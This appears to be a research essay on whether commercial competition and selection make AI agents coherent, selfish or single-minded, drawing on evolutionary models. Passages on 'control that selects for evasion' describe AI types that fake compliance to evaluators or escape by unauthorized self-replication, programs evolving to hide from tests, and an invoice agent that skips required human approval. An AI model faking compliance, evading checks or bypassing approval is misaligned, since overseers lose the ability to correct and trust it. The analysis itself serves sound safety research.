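Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent, and Hägele and colleagues found that they are sometimes less so. Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose a model follows one ranking of outcomes in 99 percent of its choices and picks the lower-ranked outcome in a random 1 percent. Its pairwise choices among three outcomes then form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) about 1 percent of the time, close to the result for the largest models in *Utility Engineering*. If the model makes 200 choices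 in a row, the chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Its ranking would look almost perfect on short questions, but on a long task it would end up somewhere different nearly every time unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes. Running a simulated vending machine for a year takes thousands of messages, so error correction may matter more there than the quality of the ranking.

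The Go results involve another property, robustness. KataGo would probably do well on a test of consistent preferences, since it prefers winning to losing in every position, but it still loses to an amateurish opponent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of a system's goals as its capabilities grow. The best evidence about goals would therefore combine an agent's choices with its internal estimates, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared KataGo's moves with its forecasts.

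### Testing before and after competition

No study seems to have measured the coherence of a population before and after competition or selection, although separate studies have parts of the design this would need. Pilgrim and colleagues' market has inheritance and a neutral condition, but only one kind of problem. The study of agents that choose between unfamiliar objects has a good test of coherence and relates the results to each agent's training history, but that history didn't include competition.

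An experiment could give 40 agents with the same underlying model different inherited instructions. Each set of instructions would contain several motives, such as earning money, keeping promises and avoiding waste. Some sets would specify fixed trade-offs between these motives, and others would let the trade-offs depend on the situation, so the agents would differ in coherence from the start. The researchers would have to confirm that copies resemble their parents in coherence.

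Populations would evolve under four conditions, with at least ten runs of each:

1. Random copying, with no selection.
2. Selection by earnings in one unchanging market.
3. Selection by earnings across many kinds of market.
4. The same varied markets, plus a rival that looks for sequences of trades on which an agent loses money.

The founders and the final agents would then take the same tests outside the market. Researchers would fit one ranking to half of each agent's choices between unfamiliar outcomes and use it to predict the other half. They would repeat each choice 30 times, have the agents act on some of them, and raise the offers in small steps to find preferential gaps. Everitt and colleagues' method could separate improvements in the agents' abilities from improvements in how they use them. To measure single-mindedness as well as coherence, researchers would find out how much money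 it takes to make each agent break a promise.

If competition makes agents coherent, a single ranking should predict the final agents' choices better than it predicts the founders', and the improvement should be larger with selection than with random copying. If the payment an agent requires to break a promise also fell toward zero, the agents would be becoming single-minded. If earnings rose but the rankings predicted no better, selection would have made agents with mixed motives more successful without unifying those motives. If the rankings predicted better only in the fourth condition, that would mean agents become coherent only when a rival punishes inconsistency, and that wasted effort alone doesn't create enough pressure.

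## Whether real AI competition resembles these experiments

Even the experiment above would take place in a market built by researchers, so its results would apply to companies that sell AI agents only if commercial competition selects agents in a similar way. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have debated how commercial competition selects agents since 2023, but they have focused mostly on selfishness and loss of control, which are separate from coherence.

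### Why competition might favor selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. The second claim relies on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet. Companies adapt agents to different tasks, so agents vary. New versions resemble earlier ones because developers modify old agents, imitate competitors or at least reuse architectures and training data. Some versions also spread further than others, and they can do so without wanting to survive. Customers may prefer an agent for its accuracy, or they may keep it because their daily operations depend on it and they can't easily switch it off.

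The part of the argument closest to single-minded pursuit concerns rules. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has every option the first has, plus some others. If A is the set of lawful actions and B the set of unlawful ones, then

max payoff over A ∪ B ≥ max payoff over A.

The less constrained agent never does worse and sometimes does better, so competition should wear constraints away, which is the third sign.

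This inequality assumes that both agents always find their best action and that everyone else treats them the same way. AlphaStar violated the first assumption, because it played worse after DeepMind doubled the number of actions it could take. The apple-picking games of Wang, Hughes and colleagues violated the second, because agents that held back did very well once the program matched cooperators with each other. The inequality better fits the bidding contests, where a dishonest bidder could promise anything and the client couldn't check.

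Hendrycks cites the Price equation to justify the three conditions. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w δ].

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and δ is the average difference in z between an agent's copies and the agent. The first term on the right is selection. The second covers any change to the trait during copying, from random errors to deliberate redesign.

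Suppose half the agents in a population have a rule against lying and leave one copy each, while the other half lack the rule and leave two. Selection alone lowers the share of agents with the rule from 50 to 33 percent. If developers put the rule back into 40 percent of the copies that lack it, the share rises to 60 percent. The developers have to do this again in every generation, because agents without the rule still leave more copies. Hendrycks expects them to stop, since competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI and to drop checks that slow the companies down.

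### The domestication objection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Dog breeding also meets the minimal definition, but breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient.

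Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that definition AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. Domestication doesn't make the systems safe, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Breeders produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality.

The two markets of Pilgrim and colleagues partly support this. Similar founders became careful in one market and careless in the other, depending on the payment rule. But the token market's rule didn't specifically reward wrong answers, so people who control the selection criterion can still get traits they didn't choose.

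A domesticated agent can also be single-minded. A retriever that fetches a ball until it collapses is obedient and has hardly any competing aims. An AI agent selected to serve its user could likewise pursue the user's goal for months and ignore everything else, including the interests of other people.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that blind selection gives evolved creatures several drives that stay the same across contexts, along with an impulse toward self-preservation, while programming gives systems many narrow, temporary targets that depend on the context. On this account, neither process produces an agent with one goal. Today's business agents only partly fit the description of programmed systems. They take their goal from a prompt, but in the vending simulations they then worked on it for thousands of messages.

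### Control that selects for evasion

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry answer the domestication argument by distinguishing *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, was an ecosystem in this sense. Parasitic programs evolved there, followed by programs that parasitized them.

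Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of a letter to the same journal, quotes Müller and colleagues' claim that some AI research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests it on programming problems. Müller and colleagues emphasize that the program generates its own variants. Boudry agrees with them on how it works but objects that people chose the problems, which largely determine which agents reproduce.

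A more serious objection is that breeding itself can fail. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, notes that breeders of animals and plants selected traits that didn't affect human control over reproduction. AI developers select for intelligence, which may also help a system deceive people and escape control. In Lande's equation, intelligence and the ability to evade control would then have a positive covariance, so selection for one would increase the other. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger over decades without becoming harder to control. But playing chess requires none of the skills a system would need to evade control, such as predicting what an overseer will check. The experiments on competing agents haven't measured this covariance.

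In one clear case of evasion under a breeder's control, Charles Ofria's programs evolved to hide their copying speed from the test meant to remove fast copiers. Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect control to select most strongly for whatever defeats it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this with four heritable types of AI. One directs itself, one complies with human demands, one displays compliance to the evaluators, and one escapes by replicating through channels that people don't control. A simplified calculation shows why the last two cause trouble. Suppose self-direction brings an advantage b over compliance, people penalize a self-directed system by p with probability d, and they mistakenly penalize a compliant one with probability f. Compliance then wins if

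p > b / (d − f).

If detection is perfect, any penalty larger than b, the advantage a system gains by not complying, is enough. If detection catches 80% of violators (d = 0.8) and wrongly flags 10% of compliant systems (f = 0.1), the penalty has to exceed 1.43b. No penalty works against a system that avoids punishment by looking compliant. If looking compliant reduces its advantage by c, it still beats the compliant system whenever c is smaller than b.

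In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates a population whose beliefs differ in how well they score on an alignment test and in how good their actual effects are. Eicher reaches a related result, that repeated testing can make deceptive beliefs universal in the population.

Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands the selection criteria and hides its selfishness, but they call this explanation circular because the AI must already be selfish to want to hide anything. That objection works against an argument based on motives, but Ofria's programs had no motives and still evolved to pass the test. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without intention. But Ofria's selection was not blind in the relevant sense, because a person had set the rule for deletion.

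Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, or phenotype, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If an agent fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem. Boudry points out that breeders judged dogs by behavior for millennia without knowing any genetics. Rare faults matter more in AI, though, because a fault in a model's weights is present in every copy rather than in a single animal.

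### Where the sides disagree

All of these authors think that AI systems that reproduced without human control would be dangerous. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and countries can already make selection favor selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that selection by people isn't blind, however many people do the selecting and whatever their motives. Müller and colleagues agree that breeding differs from blind selection, but they think that breeding can fail and that the ecosystem scenario is close. As evidence, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization, though they say this copying is not yet a result of evolution.

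Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that no measurable threshold separates breeding from an ecosystem. Without one, the sides can agree on every fact about a system and still classify it differently, as they do with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The title of Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous", indicates that they accept the danger but reject the usual explanation. An example from the token market fits this position. Writing less was selfish by Hendrycks's definition, because it helped an agent leave copies while customers paid for useless answers. But the wrong answers were not selfish, because they earned nothing and were only a side effect of brevity.

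In experiments by Willis and colleagues, selfish attitudes took over in large groups, which supports Hendrycks's view, but groups of four kept far more of the collective attitude.

### Many selectors

In an experiment, one research team usually sets a single selection criterion and keeps it fixed. A commercial agent has to satisfy several selectors in turn. In the passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues describe a company that selects for docility, platforms that select for engagement or for getting past filters, and attackers who select for offensive skill. Later selectors can bring back traits that the company removed. Boudry replies that a variety of selectors makes it less likely that one type of AI takes over, just as thousands of dog breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog.

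How single-minded agents become depends partly on whether these selectors share an agent. If each selector keeps its own lineage, as dog breeders do, each lineage can become narrow in its own way. An agent that all of them have to accept needs to behave differently for different users, which favors motives that depend on context. Commercial language models fall in between, because many agents share the same weights but have separate prompts.

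The closest experiment is again the apple-picking study. Its agents became cooperative when their rewards were selected based on group earnings, even though their action networks were still selected based on individual earnings. This is evidence that a second selector can change what agents value, but not that it makes them value more things.

### One score against three

Pilgrim and colleagues did not study a market that prices both accuracy and tokens, which they left for later work, so the example here is hypothetical. A company uses agents to pay invoices. It judges them on cost, reliability and whether they obey a rule to ask a person before making any large payment. One invoice in twenty is large.

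| Agent | Running cost per invoice | Invoices with an error | Large payments made without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | $0.10 | 30% | 50% |
| Driven | $0.40 | 2% | 100% |
| Careful | $0.60 | 4% | 0% |

An experiment that scored agents only on running cost, as the token market did, would copy the hasty agent, while one that scored them only on errors would copy the driven agent, which saves time by never waiting for approval.

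Now let the company add everything up. If an error costs $20 and it charges an agent b dollars for each large payment made without asking, the total costs per invoice are

hasty: 0.10 + 6.00 + 0.025b

driven: 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.05b

careful: 0.60 + 0.80.

The careful agent beats the driven one only if b, the charge for a breach, is more than $12. If the company notices one breach in four, b has to exceed $48. Because the three criteria are combined into one number, selection preserves the rule about asking only while the charge for breaking it is high enough. Selection of this kind could still favor an agent that pursues the total and drops any rule that lowers it.

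The result changes if the company treats the rule as a requirement and removes any agent caught breaking it. Even if the company notices only one breach in four, the driven agent has a 0.3 percent chance of getting through 20 large payments undetected. The careful agent then wins, however much its caution reduces its performance. A requirement therefore selects against single-minded pursuit where a penalty may not, though an agent that breaks the rule very rarely, or only when nobody is checking, can still pass.

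Boudry and Friederich argue that the many demands on a general-purpose AI give no reason to expect selfishness. The invoice example suggests that how selectors combine those demands matters more than how many there are. Adding criteria does slow selection for any one trait, including single-mindedness if it helps. If three traits vary independently and to the same degree, and a company copies the agents with the best total score, each trait improves about 58 percent (1/√3) as fast as it would if the company selected for that trait alone.

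### Weights, prompts, tools and reputations

In the experiments, researchers decided what agents inherited, such as a prompt alone or a network together with its rewards. In commerce, weights, prompts and tools can spread separately. A company may keep its model's weights secret while competitors copy its prompts and everyone uses the same tools. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection becomes less effective when innovations move between lineages in this way, because lines of descent mix.

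Agents are probably less likely to become single-minded when their parts are inherited separately. When everything passes from parent to copy as a unit, selection can favor parts that work together toward one outcome. But a tool that spreads among agents with many different goals has to be useful to all of them, and selection doesn't adjust it to fit any one of them. An agent assembled from such parts may have a patchwork of motives like the one the behavioral selection model describes.

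If most agents in a market run on the same few models, selection among agents can change their prompts and tools but not the values that training put into the weights. Any single-mindedness that comes from the weights will therefore stay about the same until developers train a new model.

Reputation usually belongs to a product's name, so a new version inherits the trust its predecessor earned. If customers leave soon after a broken promise, this protects constraints that put the product at a competitive disadvantage. If they react slowly, a version without the constraints can use up the inherited trust before it loses any sales. In Yang and colleagues' market, merchants barely responded to their own falling ratings. Selection by rating could still have removed the dishonest merchants, because selection doesn't require agents to understand why they are losing.

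### How fast variants turn over

Hendrycks expects that AI systems will eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, which would fit millions of generations into a human lifetime. The weights of commercial models now change much more slowly. Five of Anthropic's Opus models appeared in the vending competitions between February and September 2026, whereas a line of descent in Capture the Flag could include up to 450 copies. Prompts can change every day, but selection on prompts can only bring out behavior that the model already has.

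With so few generations, most differences between successive models come from redesign, which the second term of the Price equation represents. Selection has had little time to unify a model's motives, though developers can train for persistence directly. Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors, so directed changes replace random mutations. Boudry and Friederich say such a process wouldn't be blind either. Its effect on single-mindedness would depend on what the designing systems preferred. None of the experiments let agents redesign their own values over many generations.

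Faster turnover would also change which agents selection favors. If a company replaces its agents every 30 days based on their earnings, a plan that pays off after 90 days only hurts the agent that starts it, unless its successors inherit the credit. The 77-hour business contest had the same problem. Rapid replacement gives selection more chances to remove costly constraints but can shorten agents' planning horizons, which moves the second and third signs in opposite directions.

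### Agents that know the rules

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents didn't know what the market paid for, so they couldn't have deliberately maximized their earnings, and the market gave single-minded agents no advantage. Commercial agents often receive their targets in their instructions, as the agents in Vending-Bench Arena did. An agent that can plan toward a stated target gains more from consistent pursuit than one that doesn't know its target, so experiments with uninformed agents probably understate how strongly competition favors single-minded agents.

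Selection can also have less effect when agents know the rules. If every agent reads the selection criterion and adapts to it equally well, their scores become similar, and copying the best agents changes little. The agents would look single-minded in that market because their instructions told them what to pursue, and they might behave differently under other instructions.

Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment and explaining the payment rule to the agents in half of the token markets. Informed agents that cared only about profit would submit any short number from the first round onward, while those that also cared about correct answers would keep paying for the extra tokens. If agents that kept paying were common at first and disappeared over the following rounds, and random copying didn't have the same effect, selection would have removed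 a value that the agents held even though they knew it reduced their profit.
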